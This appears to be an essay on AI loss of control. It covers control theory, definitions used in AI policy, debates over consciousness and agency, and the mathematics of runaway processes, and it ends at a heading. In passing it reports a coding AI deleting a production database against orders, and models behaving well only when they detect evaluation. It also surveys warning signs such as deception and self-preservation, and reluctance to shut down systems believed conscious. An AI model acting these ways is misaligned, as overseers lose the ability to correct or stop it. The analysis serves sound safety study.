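# Can people lose control of systems that have no goals? Runaway processes, agency and AI

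## What does it mean to lose control of something?

Engineers and safety regulators use the term "loss of control" when the people in charge of a process can no longer keep it within the bounds they set. Aviation, road safety and nuclear power each have a version of the term. Researchers and lawmakers now also use it for one of the gravest risks they discuss in artificial intelligence. Aircraft, cars and chain reactions have no goals, but much of the writing on AI attributes the danger to systems that pursue their own goals and resist correction. This raises the question of whether people can lose control only of something with goals, agency or consciousness, or whether speed, scale and feedback are enough. The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on what the words mean.

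In aviation, "loss of control" covers an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite Air France Flight 447 in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. Ice crystals temporarily blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the speed readings became unreliable, and the crew eventually lost control of the aircraft completely. The ice that started this sequence had no goals. Land managers also say they have lost control of a planned burn, a fire they light on purpose to clear dry brush, when it crosses the line they cut to contain it. The fire still burns whatever it reaches, as it did before it crossed the line.

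*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveys how other safety-critical fields use the term "loss of control" and finds little unity. The term covers a car that swings away from the driver's intended path and the chain reaction at Chernobyl, but also a missing radioactive source and a breach of personal data, where "loss" means roughly loss of possession. The paper concludes that these uses vary too much to settle what the term means for AI. It adds that the other fields have not seriously had to account for a system that itself drives the loss, as an AI system could.

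The aircraft and the fire still have enough in common for a working definition. The people responsible for a process have lost control of it when they can no longer direct, limit or stop it in time to prevent the outcome they want to avoid. The words "in time" are important because almost every fire goes out eventually.

### The control loop

Control engineers describe what a pilot or a burn crew does as a loop of sensing the state of the process, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. The loop then repeats, with the sensing now taking in whatever the intervention has changed. A thermostat runs the loop with a thermometer, a switch and a heater. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things, which Norbert Wiener set out in 1948. It has since appeared under various names in military doctrine, factory management and business schools.

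Each step can fail. A sensor can freeze, or a correct reading can be too old to use. Chin and colleagues imagine a political party that stops campaigning in a district because a poll months ago put it well ahead, and so misses a scandal that has since turned voters against it. Decisions fail when the person in charge cannot choose among too many options, sticks to a choice after the facts have changed, or misunderstands the process. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby expressed this last point in a 1970 theorem, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In 2018 an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her. The detection did not help because the software neither correctly classified her as a pedestrian nor predicted her path.

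Interventions fail when the mechanism behind them breaks, as a car's brakes can. They also fail when the mechanism works but acts in the wrong place or too late, like an antibiotic that reaches the patient after the infection has spread.

Sometimes the loop goes wrong even though every part works. If someone puts a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, the sound comes out louder than it went in, enters the microphone again, and comes out louder still, until it becomes a howl. The amplifier is working normally, but the arrangement feeds each output back in as the next input.

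### Setting and getting goals

Most writing on AI loss of control does not define control, so Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. Someone who tries to travel faster than light is not in control either, because the goal is out of reach.

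The definition separates the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach the goal. Let f(g, s) be yes if system s can reliably achieve the plausible goal g, and no otherwise. An entity is in control of g if f(g, s) is yes for some system s available to it. It is in control without qualification if it only ever takes up pairs of goals and systems for which f(g, s) is yes. People can therefore control one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. If the iceberg had opened only four of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments, the crew would have lost those four but kept the ship. It opened five, and the ship sank. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the crew might still have achieved the higher goal of getting the passengers to New York alive.

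An entity must meet four conditions to be in control. It must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament cannot do this, and neither can a traveller who refuses to leave a blocked road and so misses a flight. It also needs a working control loop and enough capacity to respond to whatever happens in its environment, which Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Suppose a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address. A dishonest driver can scan a parcel there and keep it, in which case the driver, rather than the company, is in full control.

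Requisite variety, the least familiar of the four, means having a range of responses wide enough for the range of disturbances. Suppose a building loses 200 watts for every degree by which the inside is warmer than the outside, and its heater can supply at most 5,000 watts. The heater can sustain a difference of 25 degrees, so it can hold the rooms at 20°C on any day down to −5°C. In a blizzard at −15°C, the thermometer reads correctly and the switch keeps the heater on at full power, but the rooms settle at 10°C. The control loop is intact, but the heater can't supply enough heat for the weather. Timing matters too, since a thermostat that takes one reading a day will miss a cold night however strong the heater is. Capacity that nobody uses doesn't count, so if the owner caps the heater at half power to save fuel, only that half counts.

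Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. Courts may receive more AI-made fake evidence than they can check, and journals may receive more fake submissions than their editors can read. Like the heater in the blizzard, they face disturbances too large for their responses, but no machine has taken charge of them. The claim seems right as far as it goes, since a blizzard that overwhelms a heater doesn't gain control either.

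The drawback is that this definition is very wide. If a chef and an assistant each salt the same dish without knowing that the other has, they have lost some control in this sense. The paper accepts this, noting that control comes in degrees and at different levels, that people often regain it, and that losing it need not do any harm. But a definition this wide makes it easy to show that control can fail with no adversary present, so the claim worth establishing is that such a failure can be grave and hard to reverse.

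An objection from the other direction is that control over societies is an illusion. Chin and colleagues take it from two systems theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system and never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that observing how a system responds, and shaping its conditions until it tends to move in the desired direction, is already a form of control, though an imperfect one. That seems fair, since a shepherd with a dog can control a flock without steering each sheep.

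Safety engineers had arrived at a similar picture by studying accidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson's method STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats a plant, an airline or a hospital as a structure of controllers, each of which has to keep some process within stated limits, called safety constraints. An accident happens when control fails and the system moves outside those constraints. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain that the analyst starts with the losses to prevent, works out which states of the system could lead to them, draws the control structure, and then looks for control actions that would be unsafe. The method suits cases in which every component behaves as intended and the harm comes from how they interact. For example, two booksellers on Amazon once ran automatic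 repricing systems that each worked, but reacted to each other until a book cost more than 23 million dollars. STAMP doesn't require the process under control to contain an agent, so it can be used for chemical plants. Barrett and colleagues apply it to systems that contain AI, but only to a simple arrangement with one controller, and they leave open whether it would extend to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

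### How AI documents define the term

Policy documents on AI define loss of control differently. The most cited wording comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2025 edition describes AI systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This wording does not require the system to have goals. The report distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the passive kind comes about when competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then grow too complex or opaque for anyone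 to check. Passive loss of control therefore requires only a system that people rely on, while the active kind most naturally suggests an agent, though the report's wording does not require one.

The 2026 edition puts more emphasis on agency when it discusses causes. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it links loss-of-control scenarios to systems that develop the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

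Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, also covers both passive ceding of control and active undermining, but describes the active kind as something AI systems do "in pursuit of their own goals". Half of this definition therefore presupposes an agent. The document also says that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have, so by its own account nobody can yet say how far that half applies to them.

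The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, uses a broader definition. It defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model with no goals could meet that description. The possible sources of the risk listed in the Code include some that suggest agency, among them deception, power-seeking, self-replication and resistance to having one's goals modified, but the definition doesn't require any of them. Stix and colleagues show how much the wording matters with the case of an AI coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the Code's definition, but not under that of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, because the people involved easily regained control.

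California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025, instead lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models must identify, respond to and report. Because the category covers events, on its face it could include a malfunction as easily as a deliberate evasion. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same year is broader. It lists alternatives ranging from an AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend to one that merely behaves unpredictably in a harmful way. Either would count as loss of control, even though the first presupposes an agent and the last does not.

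A threat-monitoring scheme from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has the same gap between definition and detail. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a system departing so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the result. With a word or two changed, that definition would also cover a runaway reactor. Yet six of the scheme's seven warning signs describe something that sounds like an agent: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, and competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Only the seventh, gradual drift in a model's behaviour, could also apply to a chemical plant.

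Stix and colleagues classify loss-of-control scenarios by how bad they are rather than by what causes them. They rate each scenario on *severity*, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and *persistence*, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. They distinguish three degrees. A *deviation* does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. They draw the line between the first two at about 1.4 billion dollars of damage, a figure taken from an American government threshold for national-level cyber incidents and adjusted for inflation.

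The scheme rests on less evidence than the graph suggests. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. Those estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of the 12 is a mere deviation. Because the scenarios contain so little information about persistence, the team used the same cost estimate for both axes, so the plotted points don't distinguish severity from persistence. The distinction is still useful because it separates disasters that stop when someone shuts the system off from those that continue.

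Their scheme includes loss of control caused by misalignment, meaning that the system pursues objectives nobody intended, and by "pure malfunctions", which they expect could still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. Uuk and colleagues study only AI that seeks power, because they consider a system that resists correction harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. But they say that, under their definition, people could also lose control of a system with no goals.

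### Consciousness, goal-directedness, agency and autonomy

Arguments about whether an AI "wants" to escape tend to run together four properties that can come apart.

*Consciousness* is having subjective experiences. A system's behaviour is *goal-directed* if it keeps tending towards one outcome and changes course when something blocks it, whether or not the system feels anything. *Agency* is goal-directed behaviour guided by plans and a model of the world. *Autonomy* is less demanding than goal-directedness or agency, because it only requires a system to run without human input from step to step.

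The table applies these definitions to five cases. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. "AI agent" is the industry's name for a language model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a task in many steps. A system called an AI agent may or may not have agency in the sense just given.

| | Consciousness | Goal-directedness | Agency | Autonomy |
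|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | No | No | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Computer worm | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Chess engine | No | Yes, within the game | Disputed | Yes, within the game |
| AI agent | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, for many steps |

Autonomy is the only column with no disputed entries. A fire is as autonomous as anything on the list, so a warning about "autonomous" systems leaves open whether they have goals.

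The thermostat is a borderline case. It looks goal-directed because it pushes the temperature back when someone opens a window, but it has only one response and cannot look for another. Chin and colleagues add that the goal belongs to the person who turned the dial. A worm that fails to enter one machine tries the next, and whether that counts as changing course or working down a list is partly a matter of judgment. The chess engine has a stronger claim to agency. It represents the board, searches through possible continuations and picks a line that leads to a win, which is planning in the ordinary sense. But it represents nothing beyond the board, so someone who thinks agency requires a model of the wider world will say the engine is not an agent.

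For AI agents, the dispute is partly about evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, including agency. They rated the case for agency "weakly plausible", meaning that a few studies in narrow experimental settings found positive signs. The rating is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and it covers only models released up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

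## Must a system be conscious for people to lose control of it?

Some philosophers hold that a machine without experiences could never turn on people, because it could never want to. John Searle, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2014 review called *What Your Computer Can't Know*. One of the books under review was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns of machines far more capable than people. Bill Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) quotes Searle's verdict that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle's argument has three steps:

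1. A machine would need a motive to set out against people on its own.
2. Only a conscious mind can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious.

Searle accepts that someone could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but then the motive would belong to the programmer.

The claim that computers are not conscious rests on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a huge set of instructions in English. Someone passes him a note in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to write a reply in Chinese. People outside think he understands the language, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position, since it too only manipulates symbols by rules. He even denies that a pocket calculator adds in the sense that a person does. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational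 intelligence* (2017) quotes him as saying that the calculator's electrical states change and people interpret the changes as arithmetic. By the same reasoning, a machine "wants" something only in the sense that people describe it that way. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, concludes that a computer is no likelier to rebel than a table, and would not object if people rewrote its instructions to keep themselves in charge.

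Schroeder (2024), in *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information*, accepts that ecosystems, economies and cultures already run outside anyone's control. He sees hope of gaining control over them because they have no purposes and obey laws that people mostly understand. He sees a danger of "actual lost control" only in conscious AI that also has self-consciousness, a will, and the ability to set its own values and goals. He says that an AI without all of these can't compete with humanity.

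### Does opposition take a motive, and a motive a mind?

Even if Searle's argument is sound, it only rules out machines that intend to act against people. People can also lose control of things that have no intentions. Levine compares the misuse of computers to the misuse of fires and nuclear reactors, but people have lost control of fires and reactors without misusing them. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agrees with Searle that digital systems cannot think. But in a letter to The New York Review of Books, he describes devices "no cleverer than a toaster" that outperform people at more and more tasks. He thinks the pressing question is what people's surroundings gradually enable such devices to do.

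Schroeder's hope that people can control whatever they understand is also too optimistic. Engineers fully understand the heater in the blizzard, and the rooms still get cold. Schroeder himself compares AI systems that build other AI systems to invasive species and to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. He asks whether it helps that the virus has little or no intelligence, and it doesn't seem to help much.

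The argument might still be right about opposition, where a system acts to defeat what people are trying to do. A chess engine is a good test, because defeating someone's plans is all it does. The engine considers each move it could make and each reply its opponent could make, and gives every resulting position a score, E. Higher scores are better for the engine. If it looks only one reply ahead, the value of a move *m* is the lowest score to which any reply *r* can hold it:

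V(*m*) = the minimum, over all replies *r*, of E(*m*, *r*)

The engine plays the move with the highest value. Suppose an attacking move leads to a score of +3 or −2, depending on the reply, while a quiet move leads to +1 or 0. The attack could score higher, but its value is its worst score, −2, so the engine plays the quiet move, whose value is 0. This denies its opponent the chance to reach −2. Real engines look much further ahead, but the calculation doesn't require them to feel anything about winning.

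Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, uses chess to answer Searle. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines have no real desires, and calls whatever does the same job in a program a "z-desire", with *z* for zombie. A chess program's ultimate z-desire is to win. It adjusts how it scores positions by playing many fast games against itself, and may come to favour those with both rooks on a particular file, although no programmer told it to. The opponent must deal with the rooks whether the program desired to put them there or only z-desired it. Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable machine could not form a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way. In Bostrom's example, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible works out that people would get in its way.

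Searle anticipated part of this reply. He grants that behaviour is enough for flying planes and winning at chess, but says that a worry about a *maliciously* motivated machine requires the malice to be real. The paperclip machine, however, has no malice. It would remove people because doing so serves its goal, just as the chess engine blocks a threat. According to Häggström, Searle has also conceded that a computer could in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. It could then behave like a human who wants to destroy humanity, and people would need to stop it just as urgently. Hibbard concludes that Searle has things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in what it does.

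The chess example shows that a system can pursue a goal against resistance without experience, but not that every machine will resist being switched off. People gave the engine its goal, and it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer because it only considers moves on the board. Whether a machine resists depends on its goals and abilities.

The claim that computers are not conscious is the least secure part of the argument. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, and that in 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said AI systems were already conscious. Some theories of consciousness rule it out for ordinary computer hardware and others allow it. Even Searle left room for a conscious artificial brain. In a passage quoted in The Hedgehog Review's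 *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compares it to an artificial heart, which has to pump blood rather than simulate pumping. So anyone reassured by Searle's argument is relying on a claim that nobody can yet settle, while his critics' argument doesn't depend on whether computers are conscious.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the book's website, they argue that a machine could do both without conscious experience. A robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs, and a submarine crosses the sea without swimming as people do. Likewise, consciousness may be part of how humans predict and steer,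 but not the only way to do it. They call this a best guess and add that their case for danger doesn't depend on it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses a thought experiment to argue that a program can be dangerous whether or not it is conscious (quoted in VanRullen, 2025, *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*). If an expert reads a program's code and correctly predicts that running it will destroy the human race, learning that the program will also be conscious gives the expert no reason to change the prediction. Russell agrees with Searle that machines have no objectives of their own, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Searle's in a *New York Times* article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). People give machines objectives, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve its objective, so it is more dangerous if people chose the objective badly.

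VanRullen, who works on AI and neuroscience, treats intelligence and consciousness as separate scales and argues that the risk of extinction rises with intelligence alone, at least to a first approximation. He imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious and changes nothing else, so its abilities stay the same. He puts those abilities at the level of a cockroach or a mouse and admits that the comparison is misleading, but the argument works at any level.

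A system could evade oversight without experiencing anything, though it would need to have some information about itself and its situation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that researchers test for this information by observing behaviour, such as whether a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. A model that can tell the difference could defeat the test by behaving well only when it is being watched.

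Tamlyn Hunt, a consciousness researcher, writes in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* that a nuclear bomb can kill millions without being conscious. This shows that harm doesn't require consciousness, but a bomb that explodes when its owner sets it off is still under the owner's control. The chess engine is better evidence that a system can oppose people without being conscious.

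### Could consciousness come with capability?

Russell's thought experiment assumes that someone could write the dangerous program, and he considers only whether consciousness would make it worse. But a program might need to be conscious to have such abilities. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", a term he adapts from the scientist Ken Mogi. Researchers have suggested that consciousness helps animals to form concepts, monitor their own thinking, reason deliberately and connect symbols with things in the world. If some of those abilities depend on consciousness, AI developers will reach a limit they can't pass by making unconscious systems larger. Competition would then push them to build consciousness into their systems, perhaps without realising it. Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, similarly suggest that artificial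 awareness would significantly improve AI by letting it intentionally use the models of the world it develops.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) argue the reverse in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*. On their account, animals needed awareness for higher reasoning because evolution had already given them automatic nervous reactions. Engineers don't have to start from those reactions, so they could design a machine with any level of intelligence and no awareness. This argument is also theoretical, and it would be hard to design an experiment to decide between the two views. If a machine mastered one of the disputed abilities, one side would say that the ability doesn't require consciousness, and the other could say that the machine must be conscious.

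If conscious supremacy were true, the most capable systems would all be conscious, and consciousness would be a warning sign if people could detect it. A ban on conscious AI would also limit how capable AI could become. But the danger would still come from the systems' abilities, and people could still lose control of less capable, unconscious systems.

Consciousness might also make AI safer. VanRullen discusses several researchers who think that a machine needs consciousness to feel empathy, among them the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who calls computers without it "sociopaths". At least two companies aim to build conscious AI partly for this reason. VanRullen considers this benefit only conceivable, and points out that humans are conscious and have still created most of the existential threats they face.

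### When people believe a machine is conscious

People's beliefs about whether a machine is conscious can also affect control, because the last step in the control loop is an intervention that someone must be willing to make. An operator who thinks that switching off a program might kill a conscious being could wait, ask for a second opinion or refuse, while the program keeps running. The belief can cause this delay even if it is false.

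AI systems already give people reasons to believe they are conscious. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with almost no instructions. They discussed consciousness in every conversation, and one said that the other's words brought tears to its "metaphorical eyes". VanRullen notes that training encourages language models to talk as if they were looking inward, so these conversations are weak evidence that the model felt anything, but much better evidence of how conscious a system can seem.

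Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, feared that many people would mistake the appearance of consciousness for the real thing and campaign for AI rights. In his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he urged companies not to build systems that seem conscious. Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino argued in *Illusions of AI Consciousness*, published in *Science* the same year, that if a society gives AI systems a right to survive, that right may conflict with people's ability to shut them down. In an earlier essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio had warned that developers who try to make AI human-like might give it a survival instinct. That would make the problem worse, because the system would act to prevent a shutdown that people were already reluctant to carry out.

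These are forecasts, and the examples from practice are mild so far. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* reports that the nonprofit Eleos AI Research works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences and well-being, and that Anthropic's support pages advise users on adapting when it retires a model. These examples suggest that concern for models, and for users who grow attached to them, already affects how one company handles retirement, but they don't show that an operator would refuse to stop a dangerous system.

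Telling everyone that AI isn't conscious would reduce the hesitation, but it would be a serious wrong if the claim were false. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) warns that people might torture a being whose interests matter, or compromise human safety for one that has no such interests. VanRullen adds that an otherwise harmless conscious AI might become dangerous because people mistreated it. The dilemma is less severe because switching off a program need not destroy it. Its owner can keep a copy and start it again, so an operator who is unsure can stop it first and settle the moral question afterwards.

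People can therefore lose control of a system that has no experiences, whether or not some machines turn out to be conscious. The replies to Searle don't settle whether a system must have goals or agency for people to lose control of it, since the chess engine and the paperclip machine both have goals. Bengio, in a passage that VanRullen quotes, says that the capabilities and *intentions* of superintelligent AI will matter most. We need to look at processes without intentions to find out whether intentions are necessary.

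## How can a process with no goals run away?

A process runs away when its output feeds its own growth faster than anything limits it. A burning tree sets fire to its neighbours, and each of those can set fire to others. This requires no goals, and the same arithmetic applies to infections and prices.

### The multiplication factor

The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of new events that each event causes. The term comes from nuclear engineering. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines *k* as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A generation is one round of events, all caused by the previous round.

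If *k* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the process dies out. It still grows larger than the event that started it. With *k* = 0.8, a hundred starting events cause 80 more, those cause 64, and so on. The total for each starting event is

S = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives the same series without the leading 1, so *k*S = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − *k*). For *k* = 0.8 the total is 5.

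The same sum gives the level at which a process settles when new events keep arriving from outside. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, from the US Department of Energy (DOE), gives an example in which a source adds 100 neutrons per generation and *k* is 0.6. The number of neutrons per generation climbs from 100 to 160, 196 and 218, and levels off at 250, which is 100 times a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.6). A companion page, DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), raises *k* to 0.986, and the multiplier rises from 2.5 to 71.4. The closer *k* is to 1, the more a small change matters. The multiplier is 10 at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so a process that always dies out can still do a lot of damage first.

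When *k* is exactly 1, each round is on average as large as the last and the process persists. Above 1 it grows exponentially, and round *n* contains *k*ⁿ events for each one at the start. With *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round is 117 times the size of the starting one. With *k* = 1.2, it is about 9,100 times the size. The time the process takes to double is

doubling time = time per generation × ln 2 / ln *k*

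For *k* = 1.1, the process doubles in about seven generations. That gives people about a week if a generation takes a day, but only about seven seconds if it takes a second.

Because *k* is an average, a small process can die out by chance even when *k* is above 1. Suppose each event causes two more with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so *k* is 1.2. A chain that starts from one event has a two in three chance of dying out. If ten such chains start independently, the chance that all of them die out is below 2%. A few harmless early incidents are therefore poor evidence that *k* is below 1.

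No process grows forever, since fires run out of fuel and diseases run out of people to infect. This is negative feedback, an effect of growth that slows further growth, and it works by lowering *k*. Suppose each patient would pass a disease to two people if everyone were susceptible. Once half the population has become immune through infection, half of the people each patient would have infected are already immune, so *k* falls to 1. But the people who are ill at that point still infect others, and in the standard model of an epidemic about 80% of the population has caught the disease by the end.

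### The 23-million-dollar book

Two Amazon booksellers used repricing programs that reacted to each other, and the result is an unusually clear example of a runaway process because a customer recorded the prices. In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the other as $2,198,177.95.

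In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes reloading the page until he worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.2684, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two rounds give a price within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded, and ten rounds give the peak price of $23,698,655.93.

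Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and hoped buyers would pay extra for its better ratings. In that case, it would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a price well above profnath's. If a rival's price had stayed at $100, profnath's program would have set its price at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06, and neither would have gone any further. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, prices would have fallen slowly. The growth came from the loop the two programs formed. Here 1.2684 corresponds to *k*, although it multiplies a price instead of counting events.

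Most of the increase came near the end, which helps explain why nobody noticed sooner. If the prices started near the level to which they later returned, about $135 for bordeebook's copy, they took about 51 rounds to reach the peak, and the last ten rounds added nine-tenths of the final price.

The price peaked on April 18. The next day profnath's copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's program soon lowered its price to $134.97. By the definition in this report, the sellers had a runaway process but had hardly lost control of it. Either seller could have entered a new price on any day or put a ceiling in the program, and an absurd price does little harm if nobody pays it. The sensing step of the control loop failed because neither seller checked the prices for weeks.

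### Growth against response

Whether people lose control of a growing process depends on how large it becomes before they can act. Suppose they notice it at size 100, need an hour to respond, and can then handle anything up to size 1,000. If the process doubles every 30 minutes, it reaches 400 by the time they act, and they hold it. If it doubles every 10 minutes, it reaches 6,400 and they lose it. In general, a process noticed at size N₀ with doubling time D has this size after a response time R:

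N = N₀ × 2^(R/D)

People contain the process if N is no larger than their capacity C. The table varies only the doubling time and keeps the starting size, response time and capacity fixed.

| Doubling time | Size after one hour | Outcome | Longest response time that would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 400 | Held | About 100 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 800 | Held | About 66 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6,400 | Lost | About 33 minutes |
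| 5 minutes | 409,600 | Lost | About 17 minutes |

People could contain the process that doubles every 10 minutes by responding within 33 minutes, noticing it at size 15 instead of 100, or raising their capacity to 6,400. Extra capacity is usually the most expensive of the three, because the process keeps doubling while the responders prepare, so having twice as many fire engines or hospital beds gives them only ten more minutes.

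The calculation treats capacity as a fixed size, but often it is a rate. Suppose a team can deal with 50 events a minute, and the process would otherwise double every 10 minutes. At size N the process adds about 0.069 × N events a minute, so the team's work exactly offsets the growth at a size of about 720. If the team arrives when the size is 700, the process gradually shrinks, but if it arrives a minute later, when the size is 750, the process keeps growing even though the team works just as hard. This is one reason people who have just lost control of something often feel that they nearly had it.

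Four conditions therefore affect the outcome: *k* above 1, a response slower than the growth, too little capacity to intervene, and harm that nobody can undo. The process runs away only if *k* is above 1. How quickly people must then respond depends on their capacity. With enough capacity an hour's delay is harmless, and even a small team is sufficient if it arrives early. People lose control when the process outgrows their capacity before their response takes effect.

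People can lose control of a process without irreversible harm, but such harm makes the loss much worse. Amazon's sellers could quickly reset a price, but health officials who bring an epidemic back under control can't revive the people who died. Irreversible harm also leaves less time to act, since a team's ability to handle a thousand events helps little if the first few hundred do permanent damage.

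People can also lose control without a runaway. The heater in the blizzard failed although nothing was multiplying, and a process with *k* = 0.986 turns each starting event into 71, which may be more than anyone can handle. When *k* is above 1, the problem also gets harder the longer people wait.

None of these conditions refers to a goal, a plan or a mind. In the model, however, the doubling time and the capacity stay the same while people respond. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, so that a dose that would have cured the patient last month no longer does. When a process changes in response to attempts to stop it, numbers measured at the start are a poor guide to whether people will succeed.

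### When the correction arrives late

Delay can let a process grow, and it can also make the correction itself cause trouble, even in a process that would have stayed steady if left alone.

A bather is using a shower with a long pipe, so water takes 20 seconds to get from the tap to the shower head. The water is 2 degrees too cold. Every 10 seconds, the bather adjusts the tap by the number of degrees the water feels wrong. The first turn puts the tap at the right setting, but the water reaching the bather is still cold. The bather therefore turns the tap up twice more, and the setting ends up 4 degrees too hot. When the hot water arrives, the bather overcorrects, and the setting swings to 8 degrees too cold and then to 14 degrees too hot. Without the delay, the first turn would have solved the problem. If the bather corrects only half the error each time, the swings die out, but the water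 is uncomfortable until they do.

That remedy becomes harder to use when the error also grows on its own. Suppose the error multiplies by *k* in each step if nobody acts, and the controller subtracts *g* times the latest reading, where *g* is the strength of the correction. With an up-to-date reading, the next error is (*k* − *g*) times the present one. It shrinks as long as *g* lies between *k* − 1 and *k* + 1. If the reading is one step old, the error dies away only when

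*k* − 1 < *g* < 1

For *k* = 1.5, the delay narrows the range of workable correction strengths from 0.5–2.5 to 0.5–1. For *k* = 2, no strength works, because a weak correction lets the error grow and a strong one produces ever wider swings. So an operator who falls behind a fast process can't always make up for it by reacting more forcefully.

A controller with a good model of the process can do better than this simple rule, because it can estimate how far the error has grown since the last reading and allow for corrections that haven't taken effect yet. For example, someone who is used to a shower turns the tap once and waits. But building such a model also takes time, and it has to be done before the process gets out of hand.

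### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

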